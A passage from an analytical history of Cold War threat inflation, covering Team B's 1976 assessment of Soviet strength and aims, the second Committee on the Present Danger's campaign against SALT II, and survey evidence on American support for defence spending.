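This is a problem for Kaufmann's emphasis on a dominant executive and weak countervailing institutions, or at least limits it. In 1960 the opposition and much of the press were vigorous, and they supported the exaggeration. The president's authority was also much less useful for reassurance than for alarm. When a president warns of an attack, his critics have to show that it is safe to ignore him, but when he denies the danger he has to make that case himself, and being wrong would do far more harm than buying some unnecessary bombers. Kaufmann could fairly reply that his theory concerns wars, which a president can prevent by declining to start them, and that Eisenhower did keep considerable control over policy. He refused the additional B-52s and resisted much of the spending that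 the Gaither committee wanted. But he lost the public argument, and in January 1961 control of the budget passed to Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap.

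## What did Team B claim in 1976, and was it right?

After overestimating Soviet missile strength during the missile gap, American intelligence agencies underestimated it in the mid-1960s, when they failed to foresee that the Soviet Union was about to build ICBMs by the hundred. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's past forecasts with what the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that for most of the 1960s, even the top of the forecast range had usually been too low. His articles gave critics of the CIA a good reason to ask for a second opinion.

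In 1976, Team B, a group of outside experts, studied the same secret evidence as the government's analysts and wrote a rival account of Soviet strength and aims.

### Why the estimates ran low

Team B's outside experts traced, in an annex to their main report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), what the intelligence agencies had thought the Soviet Union was trying to achieve.

| Year of estimate | Official view of Soviet aims |
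|---|---|
| 1964 | Not trying to match the number of American missiles |
| 1967 | Narrowing the American lead |
| 1968 | About to pass the United States in ICBMs, but unlikely to try for real superiority |
| 1970 | Rough parity, now more or less achieved |
| 1973 | Doing more than just keeping up |
| 1975 | Possibly seeking some form of superiority |

Team B picked its quotations to make a case, but the early judgements it quoted are hard to defend. By 1967 the number of Soviet ICBM launchers had tripled in two years, and by about 1970 it had passed the American total.

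The CIA's draft internal review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), examined the error. It found that forecasters in the later 1960s had sensible reasons to expect missile construction to stop, because the programmes had already run for some time, the missiles were becoming obsolete, and other weapons were competing for the money. But the forecasters had no data on what could stop it. The reviewers did not think political pressure had lowered the estimates.

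The missile gap may have played a part too. According to minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), one speaker, whose name is redacted, thought that periods of underestimation follow periods of overestimation. This is plausible, since analysts ridiculed for overestimating missile numbers have a reason to expect fewer. It also means that the errors of the 1960s were a poor guide to those of the 1970s. By 1975 the agencies were already warning that Soviet missiles would probably pose a major threat to American silos in the early 1980s.

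### How the outsiders got in

The pressure for a rival assessment came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent private citizens that included the physicist Edward Teller. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman, George Anderson, wrote to President Gerald Ford in August 1975 to propose a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, replied with the unanimous support of the agency chiefs that the board should first examine a National Intelligence Estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. By then Ford had replaced Colby with George H. W. Bush, who agreed.

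No sudden event prompted the request. The committee traced it to growing concern about a decade-long Soviet build-up. Team B cited Soviet support for the war in Angola as a sign of new boldness, but Cuban troops did not arrive there in force until November 1975, three months after Anderson's letter. The nearest thing to a shock came when the agencies doubled their estimate of the 1970 Soviet military budget because of a source who had seen it, but that too apparently happened after the board's first request.

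The exercise had three panels of experts, whom members of the board helped to choose. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs and another studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third studied Soviet objectives, and "Team B" usually means this panel. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency. Nitze, the main author of NSC-68, and Paul Wolfowitz, then an official at the government's arms control agency, were advisers.

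The organisers deliberately chose people for the objectives panel who were "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat, and asked them to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the Estimates suggested. At their first meeting, on August 18, the members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the current Estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Their library of secret documents would not be complete until the following Monday. Senator Malcolm Wallop later denied that Pipes had written about Soviet intentions before looking at the data. The minutes are consistent with his denial, because they record agreement on a criticism rather than a written report, and the members were experienced analysts of Soviet affairs. But the members had plainly chosen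 their direction before they did much of the reading.

All three panels could use the same evidence as the government's own analysts. The objectives panel also heard briefings from officials such as the head of Air Force intelligence. Its members had twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short. Two members of the air defence panel told a joint meeting in September that they had more data than they could evaluate in the time available. The accuracy panel had no data on the quality of the guidance systems in two of the most important new missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, because none existed.

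### Soviet intentions

Team B wrote that "all the evidence points to an undeviating Soviet commitment" to what amounted to "global Soviet hegemony". It accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. American strategy relied heavily on mutual assured destruction, the idea that if each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first and extra weapons add little. The panel thought Soviet leaders rejected this idea and believed a country with superior forces and good shelters could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned of a possible threat "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983".

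Evidence collected since the Cold War supports part of this. *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon by John Hines and two colleagues, drew on interviews with retired Soviet officers and weapons officials. It found that Soviet planners had not built their strategy around mutual assured destruction and had wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Warsaw Pact war plans from the 1960s, which historians found in East European archives, combined heavy use of nuclear weapons with a rapid advance into Western Europe, although they assumed that NATO would attack first. The CIA's reviewers had conceded the point about doctrine in 1977, when they reread the older evidence and concluded that the Soviet military had toyed with assured destruction under Khrushchev and discarded it in the mid-1960s.

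However, the same interviews undermine the panel's view of Soviet leaders. One general described a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev trembled and repeatedly asked his defence minister whether it was safe. Hines and his colleagues concluded that American analysts had underestimated how strongly nuclear weapons deterred the Soviet leadership.

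They also found that the Soviet arms industry had enough political influence to get weapons built even when the armed forces had not asked for them. Some of what looked like preparation for victory was therefore the result of arms manufacturers protecting their business. In 1971 the agencies had doubted that Soviet programmes followed a carefully thought-out strategy. Team B ridiculed this view as an appeal to "pluralistic bureaucratic happenstance", but the agencies seem to have been closer to the truth.

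The panel's timing was wrong as well. Team B thought that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly by force. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 fits the prediction of greater boldness, but the Soviet Union never used its forces against NATO. By 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was proposing deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

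Team B claimed that civilian needs had never held back Soviet strategic forces and were unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. It relied partly on the doubled estimate of the Soviet military budget. But American analysts already had a fairly good count of Soviet missiles, aircraft and tanks, so the doubling mainly implied that each weapon cost more than they had thought and that the economy was under greater strain. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet military spending had grown more slowly since 1976 and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all.

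### Bombers, missiles and shelters

The Backfire was a new Soviet bomber whose range the agencies disputed. The CIA tended to think it was meant to attack targets in Europe and China and at sea, while Team B thought it could also attack the United States. The panel argued that range without refuelling mattered little, because every Backfire analysts had seen was equipped to refuel in the air. It also pointed out that the United States classed its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber, even though its unrefuelled range was shorter than the lowest estimate for the Backfire. This was a fair point about an American double standard, but the panel conceded that the Soviet Union had no sizeable tanker fleet and had done very little refuelling, so its case depended on signs that a new tanker was on the way.

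The panel also expected Backfire bomber production to reach "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984", up from just over 20 in service in 1976. The actual number was about 235. The panel had used its forecast as evidence of Soviet intentions, arguing that so many Backfires, together with a new strike aircraft called the Fencer, would be too many for targets near the Soviet Union alone. Because the actual number was less than half the forecast, most of the support for that argument is gone.

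Missile accuracy mattered because American ICBMs sat in hardened silos, which a warhead had to hit almost directly to destroy. Halving a missile's typical miss distance does as much against a silo as making its warhead eight times as powerful. Roland Herbst, who spoke for the accuracy panel, told the joint meeting that Soviet instruments were better than the Estimates indicated. He pointed out that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, tested missiles from operational silos and so had a more realistic idea of how they would perform. The objectives panel repeated the charge that the agencies had underestimated Soviet progress. But in 1985 the CIA concluded that the SS-19 was considerably less accurate than American analysts had believed.

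Team B was right that the agencies had paid too little attention to civil defence. It reported that the Soviet programme employed 50,000 people and cost the equivalent of about a billion dollars a year, and a public CIA study in 1978 put both figures higher. But Team B also saw no reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would hold its losses in a nuclear war to an acceptable level. It said the Soviet goal was fewer than 10 million casualties and cited a Soviet manual that promised to limit losses to 5 to 8 per cent of the urban population.

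The 1978 study found shelter space for only a small part of that population. It estimated that Soviet casualties might fall to the low tens of millions if the government had a week to evacuate its cities, but could exceed 100 million with only a few hours' warning. These forecasts are untested, but they would have given the Soviet government little reason to feel safe.

### The submarine detectors nobody found

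The clearest fault in Team B's report is its treatment of anti-submarine warfare. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force to attack because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean, and the intelligence agencies thought it had little potential to do so within ten years. Team B noted that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways of detecting submarines without listening for them, such as measuring disturbances in the magnetic field or the water. Given that spending, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some such systems.

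A simpler explanation was that the research had not worked. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the Soviet navy has a secret detector, and an even chance that American intelligence would have noticed it by now if it existed. After finding nothing, she should lower that one-in-ten estimate to about one in twenty. Finding nothing may be only weak evidence that there is no detector, especially when the government is secretive, but it is no reason to raise the odds that there is one. Some Soviet submarines did carry sensors for following another submarine's wake, so Team B was partly right about the technology. But no evidence has emerged that the Soviet navy could track American missile submarines across the open ocean.

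The panel had a better objection to the agencies' confidence. It said that no one could forecast Soviet success without a full review of the evidence, and that the chances were "not zero". This was ordinary caution, but the panel went further, which makes the passage an example of threat inflation.

Some members recognised the danger of reasoning from missing evidence. At a meeting on September 8 they discussed whether the Soviet Union might fire missiles on unusually low paths to shorten the warning time. Wolfowitz said that the Soviet Union tended to conceal important capabilities. General Jasper Welch, another adviser, replied that it had little to gain from concealing this one. Graham said that intelligence should not have to "prove the negative", and he thought the agencies could reasonably expect to notice tests. The finished report has no paper on the subject, so the panel could apparently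 apply Graham's standard when it chose to.

Kaufmann's other signs of inflation appear too, though less clearly. The panel considered ten military topics and thought the agencies had played down the danger in every one. Pipes could answer that the Soviet government was working on submarine detectors, accurate missiles and long-range bombers all because it wanted to win a nuclear war. But that wouldn't explain why each should work better than the agencies thought, since wanting to find submarines doesn't make them easier to find.

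The panel also judged Soviet statements by a double standard. It treated what leaders told their own people as sincere and any softer message to Westerners as an attempt to influence foreign opinion. It also attributed past Soviet caution to military weakness, so neither peaceful words nor peaceful conduct could count for much. In January 1977, Brezhnev told a Soviet audience in Tula that his country was not seeking superiority in order to strike first. By its own rule, Team B should have treated this denial as sincere, although Brezhnev surely also had the incoming Carter administration in mind.

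It is harder to say whether Team B's claims went beyond the plausible range. Air Force intelligence had already dissented from several Estimates in the same direction, so many of the panel's views had support among informed officials. Team B exaggerated most in particular forecasts and in the certainty with which it described Soviet aims.

### The first reviews

In February 1977, CIA reviewers wrote that the panel's alternative view was "asserted, not documented". But they called its account of the agencies' record disturbing and accepted much of it, including that the agencies had neglected Soviet military writings, sometimes attributed American motives to Soviet leaders (mirror-imaging), and looked at each weapons programme separately. They also checked several recent Estimates and found reasonable support for only about half of the judgements that compared American and Soviet strength.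 They rejected the charge that analysts had bent their conclusions to suit official policy. They thought the disagreement over anti-submarine warfare came from analysis rather than mirror-imaging.

A year later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reached a similar verdict on the method but declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. It endorsed the idea of outside review and said the two technical panels had clearly made a constructive contribution. It also credited the objectives panel with some useful criticism on technical questions. It objected mainly that the objectives panel represented only one segment of opinion, which "predetermined" the outcome. It added that the panel had spent much of its effort attacking old Estimates instead of writing alternatives to the current one. The committee also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists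 to debate prestigious and articulate opponents.

Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the Estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies already had a way to record disagreement and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 Estimate than the CIA did. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the narrow membership made sense because the purpose was to find out why earlier Estimates had been too low. He argued that a similar exercise in 1962 might well have used people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate.

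Wallop's objection is sound, but it does not help Team B now that more facts are known. Moynihan's comparison justifies picking critics to challenge a consensus, but a panel of critics can show only how strong the opposing case is, so readers still need someone else to weigh that case.

### Pipes against Garthoff

Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, defended the panel's reading of Soviet doctrine. He blamed American scientists for the idea that nuclear weapons could serve only to deter. He argued that scientists were trained to look for universal laws and so assumed that any rational government would reach the same conclusion. In his account, Soviet colleagues encouraged this belief at friendly conferences while Soviet military journals discussed how to win a nuclear war. He also noted that the Soviet Union had kept adding missiles after reaching parity in 1969, and argued that its air defences and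 shelters made little sense if deterrence required each country to remain vulnerable.

This is a strong argument that Soviet strategists did not share the American theory. Pipes was less careful when he inferred intentions from weapons. He wrote that the United States had put several independently aimed warheads on each missile so it could retaliate after losing much of its force. When the Soviet Union did the same with larger missiles, he could conceive of no purpose except destroying the American deterrent. He also quoted the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov on the danger of such missiles, but Sakharov had warned that they would make a first strike attractive to "either side".

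After the government had declassified much of the record, Garthoff concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the Estimate had proved wrong. He was not a neutral judge, since he had worked on Estimates and on the arms control talks that Team B distrusted. The evidence supports him on most of the specific forecasts. His verdict is too sweeping if it includes Team B's criticisms of method, several of which the CIA's reviewers had upheld, or its claim that Soviet planners prepared to fight a nuclear war. Pipes was largely right about the military doctrine but misjudged how much it showed about the risks political leaders were willing to take.

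### The leaks and the Estimate

Details of the exercise leaked to the press several times while it was under way, against the instructions of both Bush and the board's chairman. Members of the objectives panel wanted a wider audience for their report. On December 2, after a CIA official had refused to declassify it, Pipes suggested publishing articles based on its unclassified parts or using the Freedom of Information Act. Wolfowitz feared that opponents would leak selected passages to discredit the panel. The Senate committee never found out who was responsible for the leaks, and the panel's wish for publicity doesn't settle the question. Hart blamed supporters of Team B, while Wallop complained that the committee's report contained innuendo against Team B's members.

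On December 26, 1976, the *New York Times* reported the claim that the panel had turned the Estimate "around 180 degrees". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the claim incorrect. Work on the Estimate had begun before the panels existed, and the agencies had been moving towards a darker view of Soviet aims since at least 1973. The CIA reviewers attributed this shift to constant reappraisal of the evidence. The panel's most traceable effect was procedural. Early in 1977, the director of central intelligence told the advisory board that future Estimates should clearly label any judgement comparing the two countries' strength and explain its basis.

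Moynihan saw a larger change outside the agencies. He wrote in February 1978 that in about a year, the panel's view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in official Washington. He admired the panel and may have overstated the change. The panel's report was still secret, but by then Pipes, Nitze and others were making much the same case in public through the second Committee on the Present Danger.

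## Did the second Committee on the Present Danger change American opinion?

Moynihan's impression that official Washington had come to share Team B's view by 1978 is hard to check, because nobody polled official Washington. Public opinion is better documented. In most years from 1973 to 1985, interviewers asked a sample of Americans the same question about defence spending. The second Committee on the Present Danger launched its campaign in November 1976, three years before Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. For those three years, this well-connected group argued for rearmament without a major shock to help it.

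### Members and methods

Nitze and Eugene Rostow, a former under secretary of state, were the committee's leading founders. According to *Register of the Committee on the Present Danger records* (Vaisse 2002), a guide to the committee's archive, it had no organisational link with its 1950 namesake. Members joined by invitation, and most were public figures, many of them Democrats. The wiki Powerbase reports that 13 of the 18 members of a foreign policy task force of anti-détente Democrats joined, including the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick and Leon Keyserling, Truman's former economic adviser. The committee raised its own money and employed a director and a defence analyst.

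Pipes, Nitze and at least two other participants in Team B were founding members of the committee. *Remembering Team B* (Barry 2004) says that Team B's report paved the way for the committee, but the committee's planners had already met five times when Team B first met in August 1976. It makes more sense to see the two as parallel projects by some of the same people.

The committee's first statement warned of a Soviet drive for dominance, and Pipes wrote its next major statement, *What Is the Soviet Union Up To?* An article in the Journal of Civil Defense (1978) quoted the first statement's prediction that American alliances would weaken. The writer urged readers not to wait for "a new Pearl Harbor to arouse us" and said that a policy's success lies in the catastrophes that do not happen. This is a fair case for acting early, but it also means that a year without a catastrophe can never be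 evidence against the policy.

The committee tried to reach officials and the public at the same time. It published pamphlets, held press conferences and commissioned its own polls. Its representatives met President Carter in August 1977. In early 1979 they briefed military associations and then women's organisations. Pipes, Nitze and Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, spoke at the second briefing.

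### The window of vulnerability

The committee's most specific warning was that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union would be able to destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. This period of danger, which would last until the United States had deployed new weapons, became known as the "window of vulnerability". The argument had five steps:

1. The United States kept 1,054 ICBMs in fixed silos, and the Soviet Union knew where they were.
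2. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads. With 308 of them, the Soviet Union could aim two warheads at every silo and have more than 900 left over.
3. If each warhead had a 70 per cent chance of destroying its silo, two would have a 91 per cent chance, and only about 95 American ICBMs would survive.
4. The president would still have submarines and bombers, but submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy the remaining Soviet silos and bombers were too slow. He could attack Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would then destroy American ones.
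5. He would therefore hold back. Soviet leaders would know this in advance, so they could win a crisis without firing anything.

The arithmetic in the first three steps was reasonable, given the accuracy that American analysts attributed to Soviet missiles at the time. But it assumed that one warhead's failure was independent of the other's. A guidance error common to all the missiles would make both miss, and the explosion of the first warhead might destroy the second. The last two steps were much weaker. ICBMs carried only about a quarter of American strategic warheads. A Soviet leader would have had to risk his country on the assumption that an American president would not launch his ICBMs during the half-hour before the Soviet missiles arrived, and would not retaliate afterward with the thousands of warheads he had left.

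In 1983 Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, formerly Ford's national security adviser, to decide what to do with a new ICBM, the MX. The Scowcroft Commission accepted that American silos were becoming vulnerable, but considered missiles, bombers and submarines together. Missiles from Soviet submarines could hit bomber bases in about 15 minutes but were not accurate enough to destroy silos. For that the Soviet Union would need ICBMs, which took about 30 minutes. If it launched both at once, the president would have about 15 minutes after the airfields were hit to fire his ICBMs. If it delayed the submarine attack so that both landed together, the bombers would have time to take off.

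The commission did not dispute most of the committee's calculations, but it rejected the conclusion. It recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing silos, which would have made little sense if the danger to silos had been decisive. For the longer term, it wanted a small, single-warhead missile, which would be a less tempting target.

### The campaign against SALT II

In early 1977 the committee opposed Carter's choice of Paul Warnke to run the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Senate confirmed him, but 40 senators voted against also making him chief arms negotiator. Since 34 votes are enough to block a treaty when all 100 senators vote, any agreement he negotiated was likely to have trouble winning Senate approval.

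Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It set equal limits on missiles and bombers, but let the Soviet Union keep its 308 heavy SS-18 missiles, which had no American equivalent. Nitze argued that the treaty would leave the window of vulnerability open. Supporters replied that it limited each SS-18 to ten warheads, and that without it the Soviet Union could add more.

Smith's review of polls up to 1982, *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, finds that among informed Americans, supporters of the treaty outnumbered opponents when the two leaders signed it. Most Americans knew little about it or had no opinion. By early autumn, opponents outnumbered supporters. Smith attributes the reversal to publicity about opposition in the Senate and to an uproar over a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. The brigade was a weak trigger because it had been in Cuba for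 years and only the disclosure was new.

The Senate count was already unfavourable before the invasion of Afghanistan. On November 9, 1979, five days after the embassy seizure, the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 to 6, short of the two-thirds the full Senate would need. On December 20 the Armed Services Committee adopted a report against it by 10 to 0, with seven abstentions. Drafts in the archive indicate that the Committee on the Present Danger was closely involved in preparing that report, and it also tracked each senator's position. The invasion began a few days later, and on January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay the debate. He never formally withdrew the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

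Supporters might still have won over enough undecided senators, particularly as some mainly wanted a larger defence budget in return for their votes. But ratification was far from certain before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and public opinion had turned against the treaty before the hostage crisis. This is the committee's best claim to have achieved something without a major shock. The achievement was only at the second level of action, the defeat of an agreement, and it was limited because Reagan later decided to observe the treaty's terms, which disappointed the committee.

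### Twelve years of one question

The General Social Survey, a national survey run from the University of Chicago, asked people whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense". The figures below come from Smith (1999), *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-1998*, and leave out people with no opinion.

| Survey | Too little (%) | Too much (%) | Events since the previous survey |
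|---|---|---|---|
| March 1973 | 12.1 | 40.5 | |
| March 1974 | 17.9 | 33.6 | Arab–Israeli war |
| March 1975 | 17.8 | 32.9 | |
| March 1976 | 26.2 | 28.8 | Fall of Saigon, Cuban troops in Angola |
| March 1977 | 25.7 | 24.8 | Committee founded (November 1976) |
| March 1978 | 29.8 | 22.9 | |
| March 1980 | 60.9 | 12.0 | SALT II debate, Iran hostage crisis (November 1979), Afghanistan (December 1979) |
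| March 1982 | 31.2 | 31.6 | Reagan elected (November 1980), first Reagan budgets |
| Spring 1983 | 25.5 | 34.3 | |
| Spring 1984 | 17.8 | 39.1 | |
| Spring 1985 | 15.5 | 42.0 | |

Between 1973 and 1980, the share answering "too little" rose by almost 49 points. About 14 of those points came before the committee existed. Fewer than 4 came between March 1976 and March 1978, a period that includes the committee's first 16 months. A change that small between two samples of about 1,500 people is close to what chance can produce. The other 31 points came between March 1978 and March 1980.

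This series has no 1979 survey, so it can't show how much of the last rise came before November of that year. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, combines the series with other polls and finds that supporters of higher spending slightly outnumbered supporters of cuts before the events in Iran and Afghanistan. Their lead grew rapidly in the first half of 1980 and stayed at about 40 points throughout the election campaign. Most of the 31-point rise therefore probably came after November 1979.

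Gallup, which worded its question differently, found a similar rise and fall. The share answering "too little" was 22 per cent in January 1976, 51 per cent in January 1981 and 16 per cent in November 1982.

The early part of the rise also looks smaller when measured from July 1971. A Roper poll that month, with the same wording as the General Social Survey, found 18 per cent answering "too little", so March 1973 was a low point. Kriesberg and Klein (1980), in *Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending*, studied the surveys from 1973 to 1978 and attributed the trend to the fading effect of the Vietnam War, a rise in some conservative attitudes and growing hostility to the Soviet Union. By 1978, more people wanted higher spending than wanted cuts, as in the late 1950s, so part of the change was a return to normal after an unpopular war.

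### Did people come to believe the committee?

If the committee was persuading the public, more people should have come to share its view of the Soviet Union before the shocks of late 1979. Smith's earlier review includes several polls that test this.

| Belief | Earlier reading (%) | Last reading before Afghanistan (%) | After Afghanistan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union seeks global domination | 57 (June 1978) | 55 (October–November 1979) | 73 (February 1980) |
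| Unfavourable view of Russia | 48 (March 1977) | 49 (February 1979) | 73 (January 1980) |
| The US is behind in nuclear arms | 28 (November 1977) | 31 (January 1979) | 43 (September–October 1980) |
| The US is militarily weaker | 42 (June 1978) | 43 (June 1979) | 42 (January 1980) |
| The US should be militarily stronger | 52 (June 1978) | 57 (April–May 1979) | 67 (January 1980) |

The first row matters most, because Soviet ambition was the committee's central claim. Belief in that claim did not grow during the 16 months that included the SALT II debate, then rose by 18 points within about three months. The share who thought the Soviet Union would risk a major war to dominate the world fell from 23 to 18 per cent, then rose to 39. Only the answers in the last row shifted noticeably towards the committee's view before the invasion of Afghanistan, and answers to a similar question in another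 poll shifted away from it.

Opinion may have changed before these polls began, since the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about the Soviet Union rose from 24 per cent in 1971 to 50 per cent in 1976. But the committee was founded only seven weeks before the end of 1976, so it can hardly have caused that increase.

The committee might still have influenced how people understood the invasion. Most Americans saw it as a bid for world domination, as the committee had been telling them to expect. They could instead have seen it as an attempt to rescue a failing ally, since Afghanistan bordered the Soviet Union and already had a communist government. Polls can't separate the committee's influence from the effect of the invasion itself.

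American leaders also helped shape the reaction. *Cold war belligerence and U.S. public opinion toward defense spending* (2003) finds that the public responded to changes in American belligerence but not in Soviet belligerence. If so, Carter's response to the invasion, which included a grain embargo and a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, may have alarmed people as much as the invasion did. Gallup also notes that both main candidates in 1980 favoured higher defence spending. The 2003 finding supports the view that narratives matter, but it suggests that presidents influenced opinion more than private committees did.

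### Opinion as a thermostat

Support for more defence spending fell by half between 1980 and 1982, although the committee was still campaigning and now had allies in the government. Soviet conduct can't fully explain this, since 61 per cent of Americans still had an unfavourable view of Russia in March 1982. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, offers a better explanation. Someone who says that the country spends "too little" is comparing the current budget with the one they want. If the budget rises to meet their wishes, they stop asking for more, much as a thermostat switches off the heating once a room is warm enough. In his notation,

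ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

where R is the demand for more spending, P* the level people want and P the level they have.

Nobody can observe P* directly, so Wlezien used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. He measured R as the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". From 1977 to 1991, a 10-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union added about 6.6 points to R in the same year and another 6 points the next. Each 1 per cent real rise in defence appropriations reduced R by 2.7 points. When neither changed, R rose by 11.5 points a year.

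On these figures, appropriations had to grow by about 4.3 per cent a year in real terms to keep demand for more spending steady. Carter's first three defence budgets only kept pace with inflation, according to Bartels, so that demand should have grown during those years even without the Committee. The estimate uses only 15 annual observations, so the drift is uncertain. An earlier study found no such adjustment, which Wlezien attributes to its averaging polls over each calendar year. However, *Representing Defense* finds the same thermostat pattern in all five democracies it covers.

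The thermostatic response of public opinion makes it hard to build lasting support for rearmament through alarm. If the campaign succeeds and the budget grows, most people conclude that the government has dealt with the problem, though they may still dislike the rival as much as before.

### From opinion to the 1982 budget

Strong public demand for defence spending did influence Congress while it lasted. Bartels compared voters' opinions on defence in 108 House districts, surveyed during the 1980 campaign, with their representatives' votes on three defence bills in late 1981. In 107 of the districts, the average respondent wanted more spending. Where district opinion was one point higher on a seven-point scale, the representative preferred an appropriation almost $13 billion larger. Bartels estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion, about 10 per cent, to the Pentagon's appropriation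 for fiscal 1982. Nearly all of this came from a general response to public opinion that barely depended on how safe a representative's seat was.

The estimate is imprecise. The statistical margin of error on the main effect runs from about $2 billion to about $30 billion. The estimate also depends on working out how Congress would have voted if the public had been neutral, although almost no district was neutral. Bartels says the same events may have moved both voters and representatives, and that he probably understates Reagan's own influence. On the other hand, he leaves out the increases that Congress had already approved for 1981.

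Even if the estimate is right, the committee's work on public opinion can account for little of the money. Supporters of higher spending led by about 7 points in March 1978 and by about 40 during the 1980 campaign. If the effect on Congress was proportional to that lead, opinion at its 1978 level would have added less than $3 billion. Most of the shift behind the 7-point lead had also happened before the committee was founded.

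Republicans added their own claims in 1980. Their platform accused Carter of "massive cuts" in defence, which the appropriations figures don't support. One analysis that Bartels cites attributes 7.6 percentage points of Reagan's margin of victory to the defence issue, more than twice the contribution of five domestic issues combined.

### Members in office

The committee had more obvious success in placing its members. Reagan had accepted membership, although he was never active, and after his election he appointed many of the others. A widely repeated count is 33, but the number depends on whether one includes part-time advisers. The most prominent included:

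| Member | Post under Reagan |
|---|---|
| Richard Allen | National security adviser |
| William Casey | Director of central intelligence |
| Jeane Kirkpatrick | Ambassador to the United Nations |
| Eugene Rostow | Director, Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |
| Paul Nitze | Chief negotiator on intermediate-range missiles |
| Richard Pipes | Soviet specialist, National Security Council staff |
| Max Kampelman | Chief negotiator on nuclear and space arms, from 1985 |

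Rostow now held the job that the committee had tried to keep Warnke from getting. Reagan had attacked détente while running against Ford in early 1976, before the committee existed, so these appointments don't show that it converted him. When the hostage crisis, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the 1980 election opened a policy window, the committee gave him experienced people with a programme already written.

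Once in office, they no longer needed the public to stay alarmed. Defence appropriations grew by 40 per cent in real terms over Reagan's first five years, and kept growing for several years after public support for increases had gone. By the spring of 1985, only 15.5 per cent of Americans thought the country was spending too little on defence, fewer than before the committee was founded. Bartels suggests that the early budgets help to explain why spending kept growing. Funds for buying weapons rose by 44 per cent between fiscal 1981 and fiscal 1982, before adjusting for inflation, and much of the money went to programmes such as the MX and the B-1 bomber, which would need more in later years.

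## Can elite persuasion without a shock win support for war?

The second Committee on the Present Danger did not call for starting a war, and neither did the campaigns over NSC-68 and the bomber and missile gaps. American officials did discuss attacking the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1954, and China in 1963 and 1964, to keep each from building up a nuclear arsenal, but they decided against it both times. Hardly anyone tried to win public support for these attacks, so the two cases are weak evidence that alarm alone can't take a democracy into a preventive war.

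### The Soviet Union, 1945–54

Until August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and for years afterwards it had far more than the Soviet Union. Supporters of preventive war reasoned that this lead would shrink, and if the two countries were going to fight anyway, the United States should fight while it could still win. In *A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows that such ideas were surprisingly common in the American government and armed forces. Gentile, another historian, also finds them widespread after 1945, but notes that leaders were "often cryptic" in advocating them because striking first conflicted with a powerful American ideal.

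In a speech at the Boston naval shipyard on August 25, 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He wanted his listeners to become "aggressors for peace". According to *What are we waiting for*, an account of the controversy, he compared such a war to the American Revolution, whose leaders had also started the fighting.

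North Korea had invaded South Korea two months earlier, so even this unusually open appeal followed a shock. The public case for preventive war lasted about a week. The administration disowned the speech almost at once, though the left-wing weekly National Guardian (1950) doubted that it was sincere and put the word "repudiating" in quotation marks. On September 1 Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The Air Force also suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week.

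Some Americans liked the idea. One man in New York sent Matthews the lyrics of a marching song called "What Are We Waiting For". People who write letters tend to feel strongly, so we can't tell from the letters how many others agreed, but some supporters believed that atomic bombs would win the war quickly. Many had no idea how few bombs the country had or how hard it would be to deliver them. A committee set up by the Joint Chiefs had reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Whatever effect official secrecy had on how people saw the threat, in this case it made war look easier than it would have been.

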